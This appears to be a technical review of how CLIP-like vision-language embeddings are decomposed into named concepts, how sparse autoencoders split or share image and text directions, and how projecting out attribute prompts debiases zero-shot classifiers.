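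$A$ was trained on 80% of the classes in each dataset and tested with all classes as possible answers. The table combines accuracy on the training classes and the held-out classes in a harmonic mean, which is low if either accuracy is low.

| Dataset | CLIP | EZPC | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 69.3% | 68.2% | 38.9% |
| ImageNet, all classes | 53.0% | 48.1% | 30.0% |
| CUB (bird species) | 47.4% | 46.5% | 7.0% |
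| Places365 (scenes) | 36.2% | 35.2% | 28.2% |

SpLiCE did much worse in this comparison than in its creators' tests. The comparison used an older, weaker CLIP model and SpLiCE's default settings, and SpLiCE's general vocabulary lacks most bird species. EZPC is also faster, taking 5.9 milliseconds in all compared with SpLiCE's 339, because it needs only one matrix multiplication per image, while SpLiCE solves a new optimisation problem each time.

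The contributions always add up to EZPC's score, which is not quite the same as CLIP's. EZPC and CLIP chose the same class for 93% of ImageNet-100 images but only 72% of ImageNet images. The explanations also mix concepts visible in the picture with concepts associated with the class. The top concepts for a picture of the sea included "a hammock", which it didn't show, and the cardinal's list included "a pack of dholes", a kind of wild dog.

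### ResNet-based CLIP

Some CLIP models use a ResNet, an older design built from convolutions. After each layer adds its output, a ResNet sets negative values to zero, so the final embedding is no longer a sum of what the layers added. Only the last step, an attention block that pools the image into one vector, can be split in the same way. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, divide its output by neuron and attention head. If $z_{i,n}$ is the activity of neuron $n$ at position $i$, and $W^{n,h}$ is that neuron's row in the matrix of head $h$, the pair contributes

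$$r^{n,h}=\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i^h z_{i,n}\Big)\,W^{n,h} .$$

The researchers report that each pair's contribution lies along a single direction, and that replacing it with its projection on that direction left ImageNet accuracy at 70.7%. The direction is fixed because the sum in brackets is a number and $W^{n,h}$ does not depend on the image, so only the contribution's size and sign can vary between images. A neuron's total over all heads can vary in more directions, and using one direction per neuron gave an accuracy of 66.9%.

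Accuracy depends mostly on a small share of the pairs. Keeping the same 20% of pairs for every image and replacing the rest with their averages lowered accuracy by only about 5 points. Pairs can also be more specific than neurons. One neuron responded to butterflies in general, while one of its pairs responded most to clothing with butterflies on it.

The labels did not capture that distinction. Bu and Gandelsman described each pair's direction as a sum of common English words with positive or negative weights. The butterfly clothing pair's label gave "butterfly" a weight of 2.64, "roses" −1.17 and "grizzlies" 0.91, and included nothing about clothing. The pair's direction was also much closer to the embedding of "butterfly" than to that of "butterfly clothing". For a pair whose top images showed people, "cnn" had a positive weight, and "cto" and "varsity" had negative ones.

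### Are the words unique?

With 15,000 words in 512 dimensions, many word lists can approximate the same embedding about equally well. The lasso penalty picks one, as it picked "lemon" over "yellow" and "fruit", but the choice depends on the vocabulary and the penalty as well as the image. Bhalla and colleagues also tried a vocabulary of 10,000 words from COCO captions. On CIFAR-100 it matched the web vocabulary almost exactly in accuracy and closeness to the original embedding, so neither measure can be used to tell which list is right.

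The vocabulary also limits what a method can find. Gentile and colleagues point out that SpLiCE and TextSpan exclude unsafe words, so they can't name the vectors that encode nudity or violence. Removing near-duplicate words has a similar but smaller effect, because a vector for scarlet may be given the name of another shade of red.

The description also depends on the rule used to select phrases. Gentile and colleagues compared three rules on the same singular vectors. Taking the phrases most similar to the vector gave coherent lists that captured little of it. A standard method that maximises closeness to the vector gave better reconstructions but less coherent lists. SITH's rule fell between the two. A language model rated SITH's lists as highly coherent, but this is weak evidence that the vectors themselves have a single meaning, because the rule directly favours phrases that are similar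 to each other. In a better test, a vision model compared each list with the images that most closely matched the vector. Agreement was high, especially in the last layer.

Even a list of phrases that fits a singular vector describes only one end of it. Reversing the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the head unchanged, but a non-negative sum of phrases that describes $v_i$ will not describe $-v_i$. The head adds $v_i$ for some images and subtracts it for others, so a label such as "winter" leaves out the vector's effect on the images where it is subtracted. In one colour head, the method labels an input vector "yellow" and the corresponding output vector "blue". Taken literally, these labels mean that yellow objects make the embedding bluer, so at least one of them is probably wrong or incomplete.

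### Would other vectors do as well?

Bhalla and colleagues tested whether words reconstruct an embedding better than 15,000 random vectors do. If they did not, a good reconstruction would not be evidence that the words describe the embedding. Words were often no better than random vectors when measured by cosine similarity with the original embedding, but they were far better on zero-shot classification. The researchers conclude that words capture the meaning of the image and miss other information that CLIP encodes.

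Part of this result has a simpler explanation. The class prompts are text embeddings, and a vocabulary that contains "dog" has a vector very close to "a photo of a dog". A reconstruction made of such vectors will tend to preserve the scores of the class prompts, even if it loses other information. ImageNet accuracy jumped after the researchers added the class names, which fits this explanation. So the test shows that the list contains words near the right class, but it is weaker evidence about the other words on the list.

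TextSpan's main result is that 60 sentences per head preserved an accuracy of 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the full model. Gandelsman and colleagues describe this as reducing 768-dimensional outputs to 60 dimensions. But a head in this model can vary in only 64 dimensions, because its matrix passes everything through a bottleneck of that size, so any 60 independent directions in that space would leave out at most four dimensions, whatever their labels. The comparison between candidate lists is better evidence for the labels, because ChatGPT's sentences preserved more accuracy than common words or random vectors at every size from 10 to 60. Their advantage at the small sizes supports the labels most, since ten directions can cover only a small part of what a head does.

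The accuracy of a concept map provides no support for its labels at all. EZPC's scores depend on $A$ only through $AA^{\top}$. If $Q$ is any rotation of the concept axes, then

$$(AQ)(AQ)^{\top}=AQQ^{\top}A^{\top}=AA^{\top},$$

so the rotated map makes exactly the same predictions while every column stands for a mixture of the old concepts. Training with the reconstruction loss alone gave 69.3% on ImageNet-100, the same as CLIP, with nothing to keep the columns near their names after the start. The unchanged phrase embeddings, on the other hand, classified only 1.3% of images from the 80 training classes correctly and none from the other 20. That is about what a model would get by giving every image the same answer. The phrases have an average cosine of 0.69 with one another, so the component they share dominates the score and favours the same class each time.

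Only the matching loss keeps each column close to the phrase that names it, and the match is loose. After training, the average cosine between a column and its own phrase was 0.651, lower than the 0.692 between two different phrases. Ozdemir and colleagues read the 0.651 as a sign that the concepts kept their meaning. Comparing each column with all the other phrases would test this, because a column could still be closer to its own phrase than to any other.

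### Deleting a named part

If a label is right, deleting the part it names should change the predictions that depend on that concept and leave other predictions unchanged. Bhalla and colleagues removed the words "glasses" and "eyewear" from the SpLiCE word lists for celebrity portraits, then measured how well classifiers still recognised glasses and gender.

| Classifier | Gender | Glasses |
|---|---|---|
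| Zero-shot, original embedding | 98% | 91% |
| Zero-shot, SpLiCE | 97% | 88% |
| Zero-shot, SpLiCE with glasses deleted | 96% | 69% |
| Linear probe, SpLiCE | 89% | 88% |
| Linear probe, SpLiCE with glasses deleted | 85% | 59% |

The deletion affected glasses much more than gender, as the labels imply, but some information about glasses may remain. In the lemon example, deleting "yellow" would change nothing, because all the weight is on "lemon". Words for types of eyewear, or for people who often wear glasses, could similarly carry the information. The researchers kept the original classifiers, and a new probe trained after the deletion might use those words to detect glasses. The accuracies are also hard to interpret without knowing the share of people who wear glasses. If that share is small, always answering "no glasses" would be right more than 69% of the time.

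The same kind of edit helped on Waterbirds. After the researchers deleted "bamboo", "hiking", "rainforest" and words related to forests, a linear probe's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% for waterbirds on land and fell only from 98% to 97% for landbirds on land.

Deleting the ten concepts that contributed most to each prediction changed the predicted class for 16.9% of 5,000 images in a test by Ozdemir and colleagues, compared with 1.4% for ten random concepts. They take the difference as proof that the concepts cause the predictions, but subtracting the ten largest terms from a sum lowers it more than subtracting ten random ones, whatever names the terms are given. About 83% of predictions also stayed the same without any of the ten concepts that the explanation displays. On average, 490 concepts were active per image, so a list of ten leaves out much of what determines the prediction.

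Deleting unsafe concepts had the weakest effect. Gentile and colleagues removed or reversed the singular vectors whose labels related to violence, sexual content and similar themes. They searched a mixed collection with unsafe queries and counted a search as successful if the matching safe item appeared in the top ten. Success rose only from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose starting from a different CLIP model, reached 46.3% and 62.3%. The edit changed only the image encoder, so the embeddings of unsafe text queries stayed the same. Other parts of the image encoder may also carry the information in the edited vectors, in which case editing even correctly labelled vectors would give little control over it.

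## Whether images and text share the same concept directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns its own dictionary of directions from the embeddings, whereas SpLiCE uses a fixed word list. Researchers can train an SAE on image and text embeddings together, then check whether images and text share the same directions.

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an embedding $x$ into a long list of numbers $a$, called the sparse code, and the decoder uses the code to rebuild the embedding:

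$$a=\Pi(Ex+b),\qquad \hat x=\sum_j a_j d_j .$$

Training sets the matrix $E$, the offsets $b$ and the directions $d_j$ so that $\hat x$ is as close to $x$ as possible. The function $\Pi$ sets most entries of the code to zero, for example by keeping only the 20 largest. A code with fewer active entries is easier to read but rebuilds the embedding less accurately. For CLIP embeddings, *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* reports that 20 active directions from a dictionary of 4,096 explained 86% of the variance, and 50 from a dictionary of 32,768 explained 93%. Researchers name the directions after training by looking at the images and captions that activate them most.

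### Most learned directions respond to one modality

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on COCO embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, a model that learns by predicting the next piece of its input. They gave each direction a modality score, which is its average activation on images divided by the sum of its average activations on images and on text. The score ranges from 0 for a direction that only text activates to 1 for a direction that only images activate, with 0.5 meaning that both activate it equally.

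In all four models the scores piled up at 0 and 1, with a smaller group around 0.5. The researchers also weighted each direction by its average activation, which they call its energy. Almost all the energy then belonged to directions that a single modality uses. (They show this in histograms and give no exact shares.)

Two such directions can still link a picture to its caption. The researchers measured this with a bridge score, which for directions $i$ and $j$ is

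$$B_{ij}=\mathbb E\big[a_i^{\text{image}}\,a_j^{\text{text}}\big]\,(d_i\cdot d_j),$$

where the average runs over matched pairs. It is high when the two directions are active for the same pairs and also point the same way. An image direction for surfboards, for example, had high bridge scores with a whole cluster of text directions for related descriptions.

A direction can point the same way as its counterpart and yet respond to only one modality, because the encoder sets negative results to zero. Suppose the first coordinate holds "dog" and the second is the gap axis. Two dictionary entries have the same decoder direction, $(1,0)$, and the same offset, −0.3, but different encoder weights.

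| Input | Embedding | Entry with weights (1, 0.5) | Entry with weights (1, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Caption "a dog" | (0.5, −0.6) | 0 | 0.5 |

Images and text have exactly the same dog direction here, but the modality scores are 1 and 0. A modality score therefore describes how the SAE uses a direction and gives little information about where the direction points.

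Papadimitriou and colleagues tested how well each direction could separate images from text. Many directions, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, did little better than chance, so they are nearly perpendicular to the modality gap. This is weaker evidence of shared meaning than it seems, because a random direction in a space of several hundred dimensions is also nearly perpendicular to any given axis. The bridge scores are better evidence because they also require matched pairs to activate both directions.

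### Does the random seed matter?

SAEs trained from different random initial weights can learn different dictionaries. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings and matched their directions as closely as possible. The average cosine similarity between matched directions was only 0.16. But 512 of the 4,096 directions held about 99% of the energy, and the average for those was 0.92. The unstable directions were mostly for rare things such as yaks.

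The high-energy directions are both the most stable across seeds and the most clearly single-modality, so an unlucky seed doesn't explain the split between image directions and text directions. Similar directions also reappeared when the training mix varied from five images per text to five texts per image. However, all these runs used the same kind of SAE, and a bias in the method would also be stable across seeds.

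Agreement between directions may also overstate how interchangeable they are. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained SAEs on layers inside image encoders, then compared the effect of removing one direction's contribution with the effect of removing its partner's from another seed. In a late SigLIP layer, the two removals changed the encoder's output in nearly the same way for 41% of pairs. In two settings with DINOv2, an image-only model, this was true for 12% and 70% of pairs. These layers are not joint-space embeddings, so the percentages may not carry over to the joint space. Li also cites earlier work in which whole subspaces recurred across seeds even though single directions did not, which is a reason to trust claims about a shared subspace more than claims about any one direction in it.

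### A dictionary that favours sharing

*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* starts from the assumption that a concept shared by images and text should be equally active in both, on average. Its SAE gets a small reward during training when an image and its caption have similar codes:

$$\mathcal L=\text{reconstruction error}-\beta\cos(a^{\text{image}},a^{\text{text}}),\qquad \beta\approx 10^{-4}.$$

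The researchers call a direction shared if between 5% and 95% of its squared activation comes from images. This definition is generous, because it includes directions with almost 19 times as much squared activation from one modality as from the other. They report that the cut-off matters little, since the image share is close to 0%, 50% or 100% for most directions.

With this reward, most directions were shared and moderately active, while a few single-modality directions had very high energy. Within each modality, these high-energy directions were nearly parallel, with an average cosine above 0.9, and were never active together. They are effectively slight variations on one constant vector per modality, much like the mean offset in earlier sections. This may also explain part of Papadimitriou's result. The directions in that SAE have to reconstruct the entire embedding, including its modality's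 mean, so some of the high-energy directions may only reconstruct the mean.

The researchers then compared how much of the match between images and captions each type of direction carries. They added up the bridge scores of all pairs that include a shared direction and divided by the total for pairs with none. A ratio above 1 means that shared directions carry most of the match. These are the ratios for CLIP with different rules for choosing the active entries:

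| Type of SAE | 4,096 directions, about 20 active | 32,768 directions, about 50 active |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (negative values become zero) | 0.46 | 1.71 |
| TopK (a fixed number per embedding) | 1.98 | 1.77 |
| BatchTopK (a fixed average per batch) | 0.97 | 2.71 |
| Matching pursuit (one entry at a time) | 0.33 | 1.13 |
| Matching pursuit with the reward | 4.23 | 2.69 |

Every row uses the same embeddings, but the ratio ranges from 0.33 to 4.23. With the larger dictionary, every type gave a ratio above 1, and BatchTopK without the reward matched the SAE with it. I think this table is the best evidence that the degree of sharing depends heavily on the dictionary.

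A test on artificial embeddings with known directions supports this. When images and text shared directions, the ordinary SAE's activations had an average cosine of 0.29 with the true ones, compared with 0.52 for the SAE with the reward. When the directions differed between modalities, the two did about equally well, at 0.83 and 0.81. An ordinary SAE can therefore miss shared directions, and adding the reward did not make separate directions look shared.

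On real embeddings, the result supports a weaker conclusion: a mostly shared dictionary can describe the embeddings about as well as a split one, but it isn't necessarily the correct one. The reward favors matched pairs that use the same directions, so shared directions should be expected to account for most of the match. The researchers also chose the largest $\beta$ that lowered the explained variance by less than 5 points, which guaranteed a small loss.

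### Removing the single-modality directions

If single-modality directions encode only whether an input is an image or text, deleting them should close the gap between image and text embeddings without harming retrieval. The researchers rebuilt embeddings from the shared directions alone and compared the results with those from mean-centring and from Liang's shift, which moves the image and text means to their midpoint. The table gives averages over six CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP models, and its retrieval columns show how often the top match among 256 candidates was correct.

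| Operation | Distance between means, LAION | Retrieval, LAION | Retrieval, COCO | Zero-shot accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 82% | 61% | 44% |
| Deleting single-modality directions | 0.05 | 79% | 56% | 45% |
| Mean-centring | 0.01 | 83% | 62% | 46% |
| Shift to the midpoint | 0.01 | 74% | 50% | 41% |

On average, deletion did much better than the shift, but its effect differed greatly between models. On LAION, retrieval fell from 88% to 76% for the smaller CLIP model and stayed at 96% for the larger OpenCLIP model. At least in the smaller model, the deleted directions must have carried some content shared by images and text.

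Deletion brought the two distributions closer together. On LAION, the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one distribution must move to form the other, was 0.79 originally, 0.69 after mean-centring and 0.52 after deletion. Deletion also transferred better to new data. Centring with means from LAION left a distance of 0.43 between the COCO means, while deletion left 0.16. A user can avoid most of the gap left by centring by computing new means on the new data.

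All these figures, including the first row, come from embeddings rebuilt by the SAE. Rebuilding alone lowered the smaller CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy from 60% to 35%, a far bigger loss than any deletion caused. Neither group of directions includes what the SAE failed to rebuild, so the experiment can't show whether images and text share it.

### Other ways to make the modalities agree

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, used a different penalty. If $a_i$ and $a_i'$ are the activations of direction $i$ for an image and its caption, the penalty is

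$$\sum_i\sqrt{a_i^2+a_i'^2}.$$

If an image and its caption use different directions, each with strength 1, the penalty is 2. If they use the same direction, the penalty is 1.41. During training, the researchers also hid the same random set of directions from both inputs, so the image and caption could only use directions from the same remaining set.

They then classified images by comparing sparse codes instead of embeddings, which fails completely if images and text have no active directions in common.

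| Codes compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 65.7% | 41.8% | 30.3% |
| With the penalty | 80.8% | 52.6% | 35.4% |
| With the penalty and hiding | 84.2% | 55.4% | 37.3% |
| Original CLIP embeddings | 91.6% | 68.7% | 68.6% |

The standard SAE scored 65.7% on ten classes, so its split was far from complete. The new versions also subtract a separate learned constant for each modality, whereas the standard formula uses one for both. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting the mean offset.

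Kaushik and colleagues also proved that any completely split dictionary can be extended so that every matched pair shares an active direction, provided matched embeddings have positive cosine similarity. But the extension adds one entry for each pair in the data, so the theorem does not show that images and text share a modest set of reusable concepts.

Shared concept directions are easier to obtain when sharing is part of the model's training. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained CLIP-style models from scratch, using embeddings with 55,296 dimensions and no negative values. Most dimensions responded to both images and text, even 1% of the way through training. Non-negative embeddings with no active dimensions in common have a cosine similarity of zero, so the contrastive loss pushes matched image-text pairs to share active dimensions. The model reached 77.1% on ImageNet,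 close to the 78.0% of an ordinary version. These results show that contrastive training is compatible with shared concepts, but Qin and colleagues caution that their findings do not transfer directly to existing CLIP models.

In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) modestly improved agreement between modalities by making directions respond to coherent image regions. They worked on the hidden layers of Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that accepts images, so the result is only indirect evidence about a joint embedding space like CLIP's.

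### The same concept at an angle

All the penalties described above are based on the assumption that one direction can represent a concept in both images and text. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon et al., 2026) tested this by training one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, looking for an image direction and a text direction that tend to be active for the same matched image-text pairs, and measuring the cosine between them.

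The image and text directions for baseball had a cosine similarity of 0.58, and those for policemen 0.50. In CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP 2, pairs with more strongly correlated activations tended to be closer in direction, but even the most strongly correlated pairs were usually not parallel. If the two directions for a concept differ, a single SAE with enough entries reconstructs embeddings best by splitting the concept into two entries, and forcing both directions into one entry makes reconstruction worse. Lee and colleagues therefore keep separate dictionaries for images and text and match their entries afterwards, which improved both reconstruction and retrieval.

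Some of the angle between image and text directions could be noise, because dictionaries vary so much between seeds. Making the same comparison between two image SAEs trained from different seeds would give a baseline. The researchers also argue that a modality gap implies different concept directions, but their model omits a constant offset for each modality, and such an offset could produce a gap by itself.

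Still, the earlier account of missing information predicts an angle between the image and text directions for the same concept. An image direction for baseball, for example, will include the field, uniforms and crowd, which captions often leave out.

### What this means for a text-derived direction

Learned dictionaries are not unique, so Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, suggest checking them against directions trained on human-labelled concepts. Without such an outside check, whether a dictionary is split between images and text or shared by them is poor evidence of whether the two represent concepts differently. The possible explanations make different predictions about a direction built from prompts.

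If concepts lie in a shared subspace and modality lies in other directions, a text-derived direction has a shared part that works on images and a text-only part that adds noise. Deleting the text-only part should then help. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* tested this on FashionIQ, a set of garment photos with captions such as "is not red but blue" that describe how one photo differs from another. Adding only the shared part of the caption embedding to the photo's embedding, instead of the whole caption embedding, raised retrieval scores by 0.2 to 1.8 points. The resulting embeddings were also much more like real image embeddings. For SigLIP 2, a simple distance test could distinguish the two 99% of the time with the whole caption embedding and 61% with only the shared part. However, a whole caption embedding includes the text constant. Subtracting one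 prompt's embedding from another already removes that constant, so deleting the text-only part would probably help less with directions made that way.

If a concept has different directions in images and text, deleting the text-only parts will not be enough, because the shared part also points the wrong way for images. A user would need labelled images or a map from text directions to image directions, such as the matrix that Koishigarina and colleagues trained. The text-derived direction could still sort images fairly well, but projecting it out could leave much of the concept in the image embeddings. For baseball, the cosine between the text direction and the change in image embeddings is 0.58, so projecting out the text direction would leave 81% of the length of that change.

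If the split between image and text directions comes only from the SAE, it is no evidence about whether concept directions transfer between images and text. The large differences between types of SAE suggest that the SAE causes much of the split, but probably not all of it, since deleting single-modality directions brought the image and text distributions closer than mean-centring did. For any particular concept, comparing the text-derived direction with one derived from labelled images is a more direct test than training an SAE.

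## Projecting protected attributes out of a zero-shot classifier

A zero-shot classifier gets its weights from prompts, so the weights also reflect what those prompts imply. "A photo of a waterbird" also suggests water, which may contribute to CLIP's errors on Waterbirds. One remedy is to describe the background in other prompts and project their embeddings out of the classifier, without training or labelled images. The same method can be applied to protected attributes such as gender and race, which should not affect predictions.

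### Waterbirds, CelebA and worst-group accuracy

Most tests of this remedy use two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. Waterbirds consists of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, and CelebA contains over 200,000 celebrity portraits. The usual task on CelebA is to tell blond hair from dark hair, with gender as the spurious attribute. Each dataset has four groups, one for each combination of class and attribute. The rare groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water in Waterbirds, and blond men in CelebA.

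Average accuracy can hide failures in rare groups. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024), CLIP correctly classified 94.8% of landbirds on land and 92.0% of waterbirds on water, but only 53.4% of landbirds on water and 50.7% of waterbirds on land. If the first two groups made up 95% of the pictures, average accuracy would be about 91%, but worst-group accuracy would still be 50.7%.

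The background causes many of these errors. Dai and Joshi (2024), in *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, erased the background from the Waterbirds pictures. Accuracy rose in both rare groups but fell for waterbirds on water, where the background had been helping.

### Projecting out the attribute prompts

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues used orthogonal projection to remove gender bias from word embeddings. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, applied the idea to CLIP. They first measured the bias by comparing class prompts with attribute prompts. For CelebA, the cosines were:

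| Class prompt | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Dark hair | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Blond hair | 0.77 | 0.85 |

A zero-shot classifier chooses between two classes using the difference between their prompt embeddings. The dot product of "blond" minus "dark" with "female" minus "male" is $(0.85-0.77)-(0.78-0.83)=0.13$, but an unbiased classifier would give zero. The same calculation for Waterbirds gives 0.14. These figures come only from text embeddings, so they predict errors on images only to the extent that text-derived directions transfer to image embeddings.

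To remove the attribute, the researchers embedded several prompts that describe it and made the embeddings the columns of a matrix $A$. They used six prompts for gender, such as "A photo of a male" and "A photo of a woman", and eight for the background, such as "This is a picture of a forest". The projection matrix is

$$P_0=I-A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}.$$

For a class embedding $w$, the product $A^{\top}w$ contains the dot products of $w$ with the attribute prompts. The inverse corrects for overlap between those prompts, so the formula doesn't subtract the same content twice. Multiplying by $A$ then gives the part of $w$ in the subspace that the prompts span, and $P_0w$ is the rest of $w$.

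This subspace contains more than the attribute. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the embeddings of "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", their span includes both the difference $a_2-a_1$, which represents gender, and the sum $a_1+a_2$, which represents what the prompts share. Suppose the cosine between $a_1$ and $a_2$ is 0.8. With the cosines in the table, the dark-hair prompt has a coordinate of 0.85 along the sum and only 0.08 along the difference. Projection would remove about 73% of the dark-hair embedding's squared length, and gender would account for less than one percentage point of that.

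In a two-class task, most of this loss cancels, because the blond-hair prompt has nearly the same coordinate along the sum as the other class's prompt. The loss matters more when the content shared by the group prompts belongs to one class. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", whose span also contains "doctor". Its method projects out only the differences between group prompts, so $n$ groups give at most $n-1$ directions. Chuang's gender prompts don't mention hair colour, which avoids the most obvious form of this problem.

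The embedding of an attribute prompt may encode part of the class even when the prompt doesn't name it. Dai and Joshi found that the embeddings of prompts for habitats such as deserts and pastures were similar to those of pictures of the animals that usually live there, even when the pictures did not show the habitat. Projecting out "water background" may therefore also remove part of "waterbird".

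### Calibrating the projection with pairs of prompts

A few prompts may also fail to capture the whole attribute. Chuang and colleagues therefore added a requirement: after projection, prompts that differ only in the attribute, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", should have similar embeddings. For a set $S$ of such pairs, they look for the matrix $P$ that minimises

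$$\lVert P-P_0\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\lVert Pz_i-Pz_j\rVert^2 .$$

The first term keeps $P$ close to the plain projection, and the second penalises any difference that remains within a pair. Write $d_{ij}=z_i-z_j$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$P\Big(I+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum d_{ij}d_{ij}^{\top}\Big)=P_0,$$

and so

$$P^*=P_0C,\qquad C=\Big(I+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum d_{ij}d_{ij}^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

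With a single pair, $C$ multiplies the component along $d$ by $1/(1+\lambda\lVert d\rVert^2)$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $d$ unchanged. If the paired prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.9, then $\lVert d\rVert^2=0.2$. At $\lambda=1000$, the value Chuang's team used, 0.5% of the component remains. Calibration is therefore close to a second projection, which removes the differences between paired prompts before $P_0$ removes the span of the attribute prompts.

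### The 2023 results

The table gives worst-group accuracy for two of OpenAI's original CLIP models.

| Method | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3% | 72.8% | 39.6% | 75.9% |
| Plain projection | 61.4% | 71.1% | 48.1% | 61.4% (doubtful) |
| Calibrated projection | 68.8% | 76.1% | 74.0% | 82.2% |

On Waterbirds, both methods helped, and with ViT-L/14 neither lowered average accuracy. On CelebA, plain projection made ViT-L/14 slightly worse, while calibration improved it by 3.3 points. A small adapter network trained on labelled images still did better with ViT-L/14, at 86.9% on Waterbirds and 84.6% on CelebA.

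The ResNet-50 result for plain projection on CelebA is probably a copying error. Its worst-group accuracy (61.4%) and average accuracy (86.4%) both match the ViT-L/14 results on Waterbirds. The same numbers appear in the paper's comparison of projection with and without calibration. The later rerun described below left out plain projection, so it can't show whether the result is wrong. Until someone repeats the test, the apparent 14-point loss from plain projection and the 21-point recovery with calibration are poor evidence.

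The other ResNet-50 experiments suggest that the prompt pairs need to name the class. With pairs such as "male celebrity with blond hair" and "female celebrity with blond hair", worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 82.2%. Removing the hair colour from the prompts lowered it to 52.8%, far below the uncorrected classifier. On Waterbirds, removing the bird from the prompts lowered worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 57.5%. The difference between "male" and "female" prompts apparently doesn't approximate the gender difference among blond celebrities well, as one would expect if attribute and class interact in the embedding.

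Computing $P^*$ requires no labels, but Chuang et al. compared values of $\lambda$ by worst-group accuracy, which requires them. Using labels for this comparison probably makes little difference, because worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was between 71.8% and 74.0% for values of $\lambda$ from 200 to 1000.

They also searched FairFace, a demographically balanced set of face photographs, with ten prompts such as "a photo of a smart person". Their measure, MaxSkew, is the logarithm of the ratio between the largest group's share of the top 1,000 results and an equal share. With ViT-L/14, plain projection raised the gender skew from 0.206 to 0.349, which corresponds to one gender's share rising from about 61% to 71%. Calibration brought the skew back down to 0.200. With the smaller ViT-B/32, both methods reduced the gender skew.

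Projection can increase a bias because it deletes only one part of the score. If the deleted part favoured women and the remaining part favoured men, the two partly cancelled each other before projection.

### Text, images or both

Chuang's team project only the text, while other methods project the images. For plain projection this makes no difference to the scores. The matrix $P_0$ is symmetric, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. For an image embedding $x$ and a class embedding $w$, therefore,

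$$(P_0x)\cdot w=x^{\top}P_0w=x\cdot(P_0w),$$

$$(P_0x)\cdot(P_0w)=x^{\top}P_0P_0w=x\cdot(P_0w).$$

The dot product of $x$ and $w$ is the sum of a part from the removed subspace and a part from its orthogonal complement. Projecting the subspace out of either vector removes the first part, so projecting it out of both gives the same dot product.

Rescaling the image embeddings after the projection doesn't change which class scores highest, but rescaling the class vectors can, because it divides each class's score by a different number.

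For example, let the three coordinates represent bird type, background and the features common to all bird pictures. Suppose the waterbird prompt has embedding $(0.48,0.6,0.64)$ and the landbird prompt has embedding $(-0.6,0,0.8)$. Both have length 1, but only the waterbird embedding has a nonzero background coordinate. The table shows the waterbird score minus the landbird score, which should be positive for waterbirds.

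| Photo | Embedding | Original | Background projected out | Class vectors also rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | (−0.1, −0.5, 0.8) | −0.54 | −0.24 | −0.12 |
| Landbird on water | (−0.1, 0.5, 0.8) | 0.06 | −0.24 | −0.12 |
| Waterbird on land | (0.1, −0.5, 0.8) | −0.32 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| Waterbird on water | (0.1, 0.5, 0.8) | 0.28 | −0.02 | 0.12 |

The original classifier gets both rare groups wrong. After projection, the background no longer affects the score, but the classifier now labels both waterbirds as landbirds. The waterbird prompt has less of the shared content, and its water component had compensated for this. Projection shortens the waterbird prompt's embedding to length 0.8, and rescaling it to length 1 makes all four decisions correct.

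Rescaling doesn't always help. It lowered zero-shot accuracy further when Sharma and Saxena projected out the axis between images and text.

With the calibrated matrix, it matters which side is corrected, because $P_0$ and $C$ are each symmetric but their product usually isn't. Correcting the text gives $x^{\top}P_0Cw$, correcting the images gives $x^{\top}CP_0w$, and correcting both gives $x^{\top}CP_0Cw$. Suppose $P_0$ removes the direction $(0,1)$ and $C$ completely removes $(0.6,0.8)$. For $x=(1,1)$ and $w=(1,0)$, the three scores are 0.64, 0.16 and 0.10.

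### Ignoring an attribute and removing it

A user may want a classifier that ignores gender, or image embeddings that no longer contain it. Projecting the class prompts can only help with the first, because it leaves the image embeddings unchanged and anyone who has them can still train a probe for gender. Projecting the images instead changes the embeddings but produces exactly the same class scores. Worst-group accuracy is therefore also the same, so it can't be used to tell whether the embeddings still contain gender. Removing an attribute from the embeddings is a stricter goal. One way to define it is linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of the attribute beats a constant guess.

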